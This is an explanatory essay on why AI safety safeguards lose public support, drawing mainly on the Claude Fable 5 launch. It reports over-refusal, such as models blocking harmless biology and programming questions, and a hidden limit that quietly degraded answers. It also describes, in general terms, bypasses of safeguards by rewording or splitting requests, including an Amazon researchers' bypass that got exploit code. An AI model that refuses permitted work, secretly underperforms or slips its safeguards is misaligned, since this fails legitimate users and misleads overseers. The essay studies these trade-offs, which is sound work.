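# Why AI safeguards lose support when the harms they prevent stay invisible

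## What AI safeguards do and why their benefits are hard to see

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an artificial intelligence system to do harm. Companies that build these systems train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, ban accounts, monitor conversations and restrict who may use the most capable versions. The burden a safeguard imposes is called its friction, and most of it falls on legitimate users as delay, lost work, lost privacy or worse answers.

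In June 2026, a team of medical researchers typed "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" into Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had released that week. An automated filter flagged the question and rerouted it to a weaker model. The researchers counted such diversions and published the count in a journal. Now suppose that on the same day a man asked a chatbot to write the opening messages of a romance scam, got a refusal, tried a few rewordings and gave up. We would probably never hear about the prevented scam, because he would have no reason to tell anyone and the woman whose savings he would have taken would have nothing to report.

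Anyone with a browser and some patience can count how many questions a safeguard diverts, but nobody can count abandoned scams that way. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 consumer health questions by hand over four days, and Fable 5 diverted 243 of them (48.6%) to a weaker model. One of these was "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?", though the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer. Nobody independently judged whether all 500 questions were harmless. The team also did not record the weaker model's answers, so some diversions might have made little difference to a real patient.

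### The kinds of safeguard, and who pays for each

The most familiar safeguard is the trained refusal, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. This inconveniences people whose innocent requests resemble dangerous ones, such as a crime novelist asking about poisons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, users can sometimes get harmful answers anyway by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

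Many developers therefore add classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and flag those that look harmful. A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Developers can accept more of one to get less of the other. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. (Because real misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more honest users than dishonest ones.)

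Some systems refuse flagged requests outright. Others use fallback, sending the request to a less capable model so that the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it used fallback for almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but preferred it to holding the whole model back for weeks or months. It wanted to protect the potential victims of a biological weapon, a group that includes almost everyone. The safeguards also cause smaller annoyances. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the company charges for some blocked requests even when the block comes before any answer.

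An account ban removes the user altogether. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Users contested roughly 3.5% of the bans and won about one appeal in ten. The 11.4 million includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so it isn't a count of criminals stopped. The absence of an appeal doesn't prove much either, because the users who didn't appeal could include many fraudsters as well as honest people who just opened an account somewhere else.

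Monitoring means looking through conversations for patterns that no single message reveals. It matters because much of what criminals ask for is ordinary. One scam network in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) posed as law firms that could recover stolen money, and its members used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. A filter that checks one request at a time will find little wrong with a translation. But monitoring also reduces users' privacy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that every user of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

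Finally, a developer can limit a less restricted version of a model to verified users, which is called trusted access. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. This inconveniences everyone outside the group, including people with good reasons to be in it. It benefits people who depend on software that an attacker would otherwise have broken into.

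In most of these cases, safeguards burden one group of people and benefit another. OpenAI shut down an operation it named "Date Bait", which advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but it based this estimate on the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network, probably based around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that may also have reached hundreds of targets. The total losses are unknown. The people these networks would have targeted next may have benefited a good deal from the bans, without bearing any of the burden or ever finding out. Honest users who put up with monitoring gained nothing they could notice.

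When the danger is a catastrophe, the people a safeguard blocks are also among those it protects. A safeguard against biological weapons protects the biologist it blocks as well as her neighbours. But she alone loses an afternoon to it, and her share of the benefit is a slight reduction in a risk she never felt.

### What counts as prevented harm

Prevented harm is the difference between the harm that would have occurred without a safeguard and the harm that did occur. The first quantity is counterfactual, so nobody ever observes it.

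Suppose that a scam network with full use of a chatbot would defraud 300 people in a month. The developer bans the network, which then switches to a model with clumsier translations and defrauds 260 people, so the ban protects 40. Police could in principle count the 260 victims, but the 300 is an estimate. If it is 15% too high, the true figure is about 261, and the ban protects only one person.

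The network's move to another model is an example of displacement, in which a blocked person reaches the same goal with another tool. How much displacement limits a safeguard depends on the AI system's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. If a free alternative works equally well, the uplift is close to zero and blocking the person prevents almost no harm.

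In one real case that OpenAI documented, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then searched for traces of the campaign and found hashtags and memes with hardly any audience, with single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv.

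The refusal did not stop the campaign, and OpenAI knows this only because the user came back to ChatGPT. Even in this case, it is unclear what difference the refusal made. ChatGPT's help might have made the campaign more persuasive, or it might have only produced more cartoons that nobody looked at.

### The preparedness paradox and two ideas often confused with it

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger exaggerated because preparation kept the damage small. The Year 2000 problem is the usual example. Programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, little broke on January 1, 2000, and some historians later described the effort as an overreaction. (The phrase is older and has had other meanings. General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing in 1949 for a budgeting problem: the army had to be ready, and paying for readiness could bankrupt the country.)

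An uneventful year is what one would expect if a safeguard works, but also if nobody was planning an attack. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the lack of incidents alone. The paradox is that people treat this lack of incidents as evidence that there was never any danger. People can also make the opposite mistake and credit a useless measure for the quiet. Its seller can claim that credit every uneventful year, which helps security theatre persist, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

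In the early 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for something different. He observed that most cases of a disease come from people at low risk, because they far outnumber those at high risk. In figures that Rose used, mothers under 30 each had a very small chance of having a child with Down's syndrome but accounted for half of all cases, while mothers aged 40 and over accounted for 13%. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern over 29 years of follow-up in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, where most dementia arose among people whom doctors would have considered at normal risk. Prevention therefore often has to involve everybody, and a measure that helps the population a great deal "offers little to each participating individual", in Rose's words as quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*.

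During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used Rose's term "prevention paradox" to mean the preparedness paradox, and the two are still confused. Rose's paradox can occur even when the benefit is visible and nobody is mistaken about it. Health officials could measure the fall in deaths exactly, and every participant could believe the figure, but each of them would still have gained very little. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that this small individual gain can by itself weaken public support.

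AI safeguards share that part of the problem, but the rest of Rose's account fits them less well, at least for biological weapons, where the danger comes from a few malicious people rather than millions of slightly risky ones. Better evidence about prevented harm could correct the preparedness paradox, but a biologist blocked by a safeguard would still lose an afternoon of work for a tiny personal gain, even if she accepted all of that evidence.

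A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. The term describes a forecast's effect on events, whereas the preparedness paradox concerns how people judge the danger afterwards. Either can occur without the other. The people of Nineveh may have thanked Jonah for the warning, and people may undervalue routine maintenance that prevents failures nobody predicted. The two can also occur together. Anthropic warned that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and if its safeguards work, the warning will look exaggerated.

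### The claim to test, and two rivals

The explanation for why AI safeguards might lose support is a chain with five links:

1. **Visible cost.** Users notice blocks, bans and lost privacy, and they can count and publicise them.
2. **Invisible benefit.** The harm that a safeguard prevents leaves little or no trace.
3. **Mistaken learning.** People take the resulting quiet as a sign that the danger was small.
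4. **Political or commercial pressure.** Customers, competitors or politicians push for fewer restrictions.
5. **Weaker safeguard.** The developer or government gives way, and more harmful requests get through.

This chain can seem complete when only part of it is present. After the Fable 5 launch, Fortune (2026) reported sharp pushback from across the AI community, including safety experts. Anthropic apologised and made visible a previously hidden safeguard on AI development work. In August it retrained its biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. These changes did not necessarily weaken the safeguards, though they look like a retreat under pressure. The critics' main complaint, according to the news site Silicon Canals, was that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction, and a disclosed restriction can be just as strict. Fewer false positives make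 a classifier weaker only if false negatives rise. Anthropic reports that it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Users could notice the drop in fallbacks, but they had no similar way to check how much harmful material the new version missed.

One rival explanation is that support falls because some safeguards do little good, and people have correctly noticed. An episode from June 2026 lends this some support. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and in one case got the model to produce code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and concluded that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained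 a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that this classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking that behaviour prevents hardly any harm, and a programmer inconvenienced by it is right to complain. Anthropic defends such blocks in general as a buffer, because someone who finds a minor bypass gets through only harmless requests and is still some way from the dangerous ones.

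The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. This evidence would be limited whether the safeguards' benefits are hidden or don't exist. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the safeguards.

The other rival explanation is that public support has not fallen much. The complaints about Fable 5 came largely from people who work on or with AI and push these systems hard enough to hit their limits. They are articulate and well placed to be heard, but they are a small part of the population. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may never trigger a classifier, and so has no reason to resent one. If most people are in that position, the question is how a small group of users influences companies and officials, which may have little to do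 with wider public opinion.

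## How blocking rare misuse burdens many legitimate users

Most of the people Fable 5's classifiers interrupted were probably doing nothing wrong. The number of legitimate users a classifier blocks depends on how rare misuse is and where the developer sets the threshold for blocking.

### How a classifier decides

A developer first writes down which requests the classifier should catch and which it should allow. Anthropic calls this set of rules the classifier's constitution. The developer then gathers example requests of both kinds and trains a small model to tell them apart. The classifier gives each real request a score, which we can think of as a number between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples, and the system blocks anything above a threshold the developer has chosen.

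A classifier scores a request by its text, which often doesn't reveal what the person wants. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask nearly identical questions about that work, and no threshold would block the poisoner without also blocking the pharmacologist.

The developer can choose the threshold by running the classifier on requests that people have already labelled and counting the mistakes at each setting. A threshold of 0.9 might stop only blatantly harmful requests. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch more of the disguised ones, but would also block more harmless requests that look similar. Because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, no setting can both catch every harmful request and allow every harmless one.

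A safety margin lowers the threshold for blocking even further. Anthropic intends to block cybersecurity requests it considers clearly harmful (building a chain of software exploits) and those it considers ambiguous (looking for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do). The margin extends the block to requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful.

Anthropic's false-positive statistics leave out some of the harmless requests its classifiers block. The company counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on something outside the list of topics it is supposed to catch. Virology is on that list, so blocking an honest virologist's harmless request doesn't count as a mistake, even though she loses as much as someone blocked over a topic outside the list.

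### The base-rate arithmetic

If an AI service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, then 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests blocks 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, it wrongly blocks about 10,000. Only about 1% of its blocks are correct, even though it handles 95% of harmful requests and 99.9% of harmless ones properly.

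If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the share of harmless requests blocked, the share of blocks that are correct is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, this share depends heavily on *f*. Cutting *f* from 0.1% to 0.01% leaves about 1,000 wrong blocks and raises the correct share to about 9%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

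| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Wide safety margin: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |

The bottom row shows the top row's classifier with a wide safety margin added. It stops four more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 90,000 more legitimate ones, or 22,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the margin is worthwhile only if stopping each of those four requests prevents more than $22,500 of harm on average. Stopping someone who has even a small chance of making a biological weapon would easily prevent that much expected harm, but stopping a scam message that the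 sender could have written himself probably wouldn't. So a low share of correct blocks doesn't by itself show that a classifier is too strict.

All of these numbers, including the base rate, are made up. Nobody outside the companies knows the real base rate, and the companies can count only the misuse they detect.

The 95% figure also overstates the classifier's protection, because people who want to do harm can try again. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, someone who tried 20 times would succeed about 64% of the time. Rewordings of the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. An honest user has less reason to keep trying and may give up.

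The 10,000 wrong blocks fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden kind, and those people might run into several in an hour. If the blocks were spread evenly, they would hardly bother anyone, since a person who made ten requests a day would run into one about every three months.

### Complaints before Fable 5

Users complained about needless refusals well before 2026, though the early refusals mostly came from the model's own training rather than a separate classifier. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Users made similar complaints about Anthropic's Claude 2.1. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily.

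SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, describes a surge in complaints about classifiers after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In April 2026, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, filed more than 30 reports of unjustified policy violations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The classifiers blocked one user's prompts in Russian, and other users' cybersecurity teaching material and computational work in structural biology. Some users had an exemption for security work, but the system didn't recognise it when they connected through the API, which lets other software call the model.

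Thirty reports are not many for a widely used product, and the count could have risen simply because more people were using Claude Code or because the first complaints encouraged others to add theirs. The reports establish that the problem existed and what kind of work it interrupted, but not how common it was.

### How often Fable 5 blocked people

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and said she expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline over time. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered a fallback in under 5% of sessions on average.

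Users soon reported blocks on ordinary biology questions, and some reported a block on "hello". The block on "hello" is hard to interpret without knowing what else the system sent to the classifier, such as project files. The biology blocks are easy to confirm. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a user called seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects, and gave Opus 4.8 the same questions for comparison.

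Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, and Opus 4.8 blocked none. Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 questions in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It answered every question in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

This was a small test on a single configuration, and a different choice of subjects could have moved the overall rate from 36% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. The results for each subject are more informative. The classifier blocked introductory biology more often than virology, which seconds0 describes as a misfire. But Anthropic had meant to block almost all biology at launch, so the classifier mostly worked as intended, and the problem was that it was meant to block so much.

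These results are compatible with Anthropic's 5% figure. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or security, so a biology teacher could be blocked almost every time while the average stayed low. The trained model wasn't the main source of the friction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the release, reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts in the general areas the company tested.

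Anthropic's figure also counts sessions, and a session can be one question or a whole day's work. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (cozypet) objects that an AI agent working on its own for eight hours may make hundreds of calls to the model, each of which could trigger the classifier. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering it, a run of 300 calls would do so at least once about 26% of the time. An average over all sessions, many of them short, is therefore a poor guide to the rate for long ones. Anthropic was advertising Fable 5 for this kind of long work.

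The effect of a trigger also varied. In Anthropic's own apps, the request went to Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. Developers using the main API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. In the tests by seconds0, which ran through Claude Code, blocks appeared as error messages about an apparent policy violation by the user. One such error could halt a larger job shared by several agents.

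In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi thought that many of the complaints used the wrong comparison. Anthropic was not about to release the same model without safeguards, so users who got Opus 5% of the time would realistically have got it all of the time otherwise. It seems right that users generally gained from the launch, and Opus 4.8 stayed available to anyone who preferred it. The argument is weaker for people in the blocked fields. A biologist gained almost nothing from Fable 5 in her own work, and might reasonably compare it with another company's model.

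The safeguards that caused this friction also blocked harmful use in tests. Anthropic found that when testers made no attempt to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a general bypass in a short testing period. These tests measure what the safeguards block, but not how much harm they prevent.

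### The safeguard users couldn't see

The angriest complaints in June were about a safeguard that, by Anthropic's estimate, affected hardly anyone. Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 from helping competitors build frontier language models, because those competitors might release equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It had Fable 5 answer such requests less well, without notifying users, instead of blocking the requests or switching models.

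The original system card, which thezvi quotes, listed three ways to apply the limits. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, use "steering vectors" to adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or make small changes to the model's trained parameters. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

People quickly confused these numbers with each other and with the 5%. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gives the 0.03% of traffic as a share of developers. thezvi describes the visible safeguards as firing on about 5% of a user's queries, when Anthropic had counted sessions. The difference matters because if the 0.1% of organisations had sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their traffic would have run into the hidden limits. Organisations that build AI models probably send more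 than their share, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its AI components himself. He worried that techniques once confined to AI laboratories are now part of ordinary software development, and that Anthropic had given examples of frontier work without clearly defining it. If Claude gave him bad advice about training a model, he couldn't know whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

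If 5% of Claude's answers were poor for ordinary reasons, that would be 5,000 out of every 100,000, and the hidden limits would spoil about 30 more. A typical user who blamed the limits for a poor answer would be wrong more than 99% of the time. But users had no way to check, and some of them were doing the kind of work the limits targeted. thezvi argued that worry spreading to 3% of queries would do more damage than visibly switching models in 0.3% of them.

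Anthropic had described the limits in a paragraph of a 319-page document, but it gave users no sign when a particular answer was affected. Many critics objected specifically to this omission. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters were frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He thought the hidden ones did the damage.

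Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who wrote that the policy made it much easier to dismiss AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he was right, the safeguard weakened people's belief in the danger itself as well as their support for the safeguard, even though it blocked no requests.

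Anthropic backed down within two days, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model. In its apology, which thezvi reproduces, the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request and resending it until they learn what triggers it, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests than the ones it wants to stop. A hidden safeguard can be narrow because it doesn't give people this feedback. Anthropic warned that making the limits visible would therefore mean more false positives for a while.

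The revised *System Card* drops the 0.03% estimate from its description of the safeguard and states only that the vast majority of AI development should be unaffected, so we can't tell how many extra false positives the change caused. Many users clearly preferred a safeguard they could see, even though it would block more of them, so the number of wrong blocks doesn't fully measure the friction.

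### How people react to a refusal

Experiments suggest that how a system denies a request matters a good deal. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of denial. Participants found brief denials that gave no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other styles. They generally liked denials that steered them towards something else.

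In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu et al., 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs. The best-received strategy was partial help, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Whether the user's motive was innocent made almost no difference. The researchers also tested nine leading models and found that they rarely gave partial help on their own.

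Fallback resembles partial help because the user still gets an answer, but a weaker model writes it. That model may leave out something harmless that the user needed, or answer a dangerous question as fully as it can. Explanations and partial answers also have a drawback that these experiments didn't measure. An explanation that helps an honest user rephrase a request also helps a dishonest one. Anthropic described this difficulty with visible safeguards, and it limits how informative a refusal can safely be.

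People in the experiments judged sample exchanges, so they lost nothing when the chatbot refused. If a refusal stopped a programmer's overnight job at 2 a.m., the programmer might not care much how politely it was worded. The experiments also don't show whether better refusals make people more willing to support safeguards or only less annoyed by a chatbot.

### What has reduced the friction, and by how much

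A developer can reduce wrong blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through. It can also train a classifier that better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, which can reduce both wrong blocks and missed harmful requests. Or it can decide to block fewer kinds of requests. All of these look the same to a user, who just sees fewer interruptions.

The friction at first got worse when Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had suspended the model in June because of US export controls, and relaunched it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier trained in response to the Amazon researchers' bypass. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes programmers whose routine tasks, including one search for unused lines of code, kept falling back to Opus 4.8. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a prompt or project file seemed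 to trigger the classifier, although both are everyday programming terms and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. These were mostly complaints from forums such as Reddit, so they again show what kind of work suffered but not how much.

The August biology update mostly improved the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. It also narrowed the safety margin. These changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If that cut applied evenly to the 500 health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues tried in June, Fable 5 would divert about 36 of them instead of 243.

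*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's introduction to the next version of the model, describes the 85% as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is narrower than all biology fallbacks and better matches who benefited, since most of the improvement went to patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology or drug development. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to keep using Opus models.

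Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 causes around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Elsewhere in the announcement, it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same thing. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic had previously blocked vulnerability hunting on purpose. Allowing it spares defenders many interruptions, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate, and it may also help some attackers.

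Better engineering can also reduce the refusals and computing that classifiers add. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an Anthropic system that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The newer system runs a light first check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. It used about a fortieth of the computing of a baseline classifier that examined every exchange.

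A false positive rate of 0.05% is a big improvement, but at the base rate assumed above, it would still produce about 5,000 wrong blocks in 10 million requests, and only about 2% of blocks would be correct. These systems also target a fairly narrow set of dangerous requests. Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range, so they are unlikely to reach 0.05% soon.

### Letting verified users through

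Trusted access lowers the base rate of misuse within a group of users by having the developer check who they are and what they do for a living. Requests that look alarming from a stranger can then be recognized as ordinary. Among verified vaccine researchers, questions about growing viruses are common and malicious ones presumably very rare, so a classifier tuned for the general public would be wrong almost every time it flagged a request.

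Anthropic runs two verification schemes for professionals. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives them models, including Mythos, with safeguards that permit more biology. For security work, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers of access in October, with fewer blocks for teams that qualify. In the same announcement, the company acknowledges that its general models still block most cybersecurity work. For professionals in either field, verification is now the main way to use the best models at work.

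Verified access has been slow to reach biologists. At the June launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access "in the coming weeks". It had enrolled its first participants by late August, about eleven weeks later. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations at release. Verification is also easier for people with an employer and a recognised job. A self-taught programmer who looks for security flaws in her spare time, or a scientist at a small institute abroad, may have an equally good reason to ask for access but much less proof of it. The scheme also relies more on vetting to prevent misuse, because a malicious insider at an approved laboratory would meet fewer obstacles than before.

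### The costs of monitoring

Monitoring affects every user, while a classifier interrupts only those whose requests look suspicious. Anthropic applied Fable 5's 30-day storage rule even to business customers who reached the model through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It stored the data to catch attacks spread across many requests and to find and correct false positives. Users therefore gave up some privacy partly so that the classifiers would interrupt them less often.

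A hospital or law firm may have promised its patients or clients confidentiality, so 30 days of storage on someone else's computers could rule the model out. Businesses complained, and Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative. Under the new arrangement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. This should work well against an outsider who has stolen a customer's password, but it seems weaker if the person misusing the model also reviews its use.

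The new arrangement was due to be phased in from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. This is perhaps the clearest case among the changes to Fable 5 of customer complaints loosening a safeguard, since the company gave up the stored records before the replacement was ready. It may have judged that large, identifiable businesses posed little risk.

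Monitoring can also lead to a ban, which burdens a user much more than a block does. Even users who won their appeals against Anthropic's bans lost access to the service until the company reinstated them, and the ban may have interrupted something they were working on.

Outsiders often cannot judge whether a ban was fair. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Legitimate research on dangerous diseases could also fit that description. The block may be among the most valuable uses of any AI safeguard if the scientists were planning a weapon, but it was a serious mistake if they were working on a vaccine. In either case, the public would so far have seen a group of scientists lose access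 and no attack occur.

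## Why a prevented harm leaves no evidence

When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can record what the user typed, when, and from which account, but usually not what the user did next. Suppose someone asks for a program that copies the passwords saved in a web browser and sends them to another computer, and the classifier blocks the request. The user may have been a student on a security course who then did the exercise without help, a teenager who wanted to read his ex-girlfriend's email and soon lost interest, or a would-be thief who couldn't have got the program to run even with the code. A more skilled thief might have put the same request to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's safeguards, and then emptied forty bank accounts. Or the block might have prevented those thefts.

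Only in the last case did the block prevent any harm, but the log entry is identical in all five.

Developers occasionally learn what happened next, often because it was terrible. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, and the company banned it after a human review. According to the authorities, the teenager killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company discovered a second account only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed it. Until then, the ban looked no different to OpenAI from one that had worked.

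Accounts differ even on what the reviewers saw in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that they found no credible and imminent planning that met the company's threshold for telling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's investigators did see a credible threat and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part.

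If the ban had turned the teenager away from violence, the public would probably never have heard about it, and OpenAI would have had little reason to look at the account again. The public therefore hears disproportionately about failures, which can make safeguards look worse than they are.

### The missing outcomes

The harm prevented by blocking a request is the harm that would follow if the developer answered it, minus the harm that follows if the developer blocks it. Nobody can observe both amounts for the same request. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing-data problem, in which at least one of the two amounts is unknown for every request.

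Researchers usually get around this lack of evidence by comparing averages. To test a headache pill, they give it to a random half of the patients, and the other half show roughly what would have happened without it. A developer could run a similar trial on mildly risky requests, but it could not responsibly answer a random half of the requests for help making nerve gas.

Comparisons can also mislead when the cases affect each other. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that one person's outcome may depend on who else was treated, so that with *N* people each has 2 to the power *N* possible outcomes instead of two. If a developer bans one of ten scam gangs, the other nine may pick up its victims. The banned gang would do much worse than the rest, so the ban would look like a success even if the public lost as much money as before.

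A related difficulty, the selective-labels problem, arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone records. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a bank sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to learn only from the accepted cases, and De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for skewed samples often fail here. Such corrections could fail for a classifier that blocks every question about cultivating anthrax, because there would be no answered questions from which to learn what would have followed.

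The problem gets harder when the person who made the decision knew things that aren't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge, and the staff who decide which AI accounts to ban may be in a similar position.

An AI developer mostly doesn't know what people did with the answers it gave them, unlike a bank, which finds out what happened to the loans it made. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of how people use chatbots, one participant went through 16 follow-up exchanges and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript looked like a failure, but the participant reported in a note that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time. A log that doesn't show whether an honest user got correct citations probably won't show whether a scammer's email fooled anyone.

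### How much a quiet year should change someone's mind

A year without attacks gives us some evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much. We multiply our starting belief in each explanation by the probability of a year without attacks if that explanation is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

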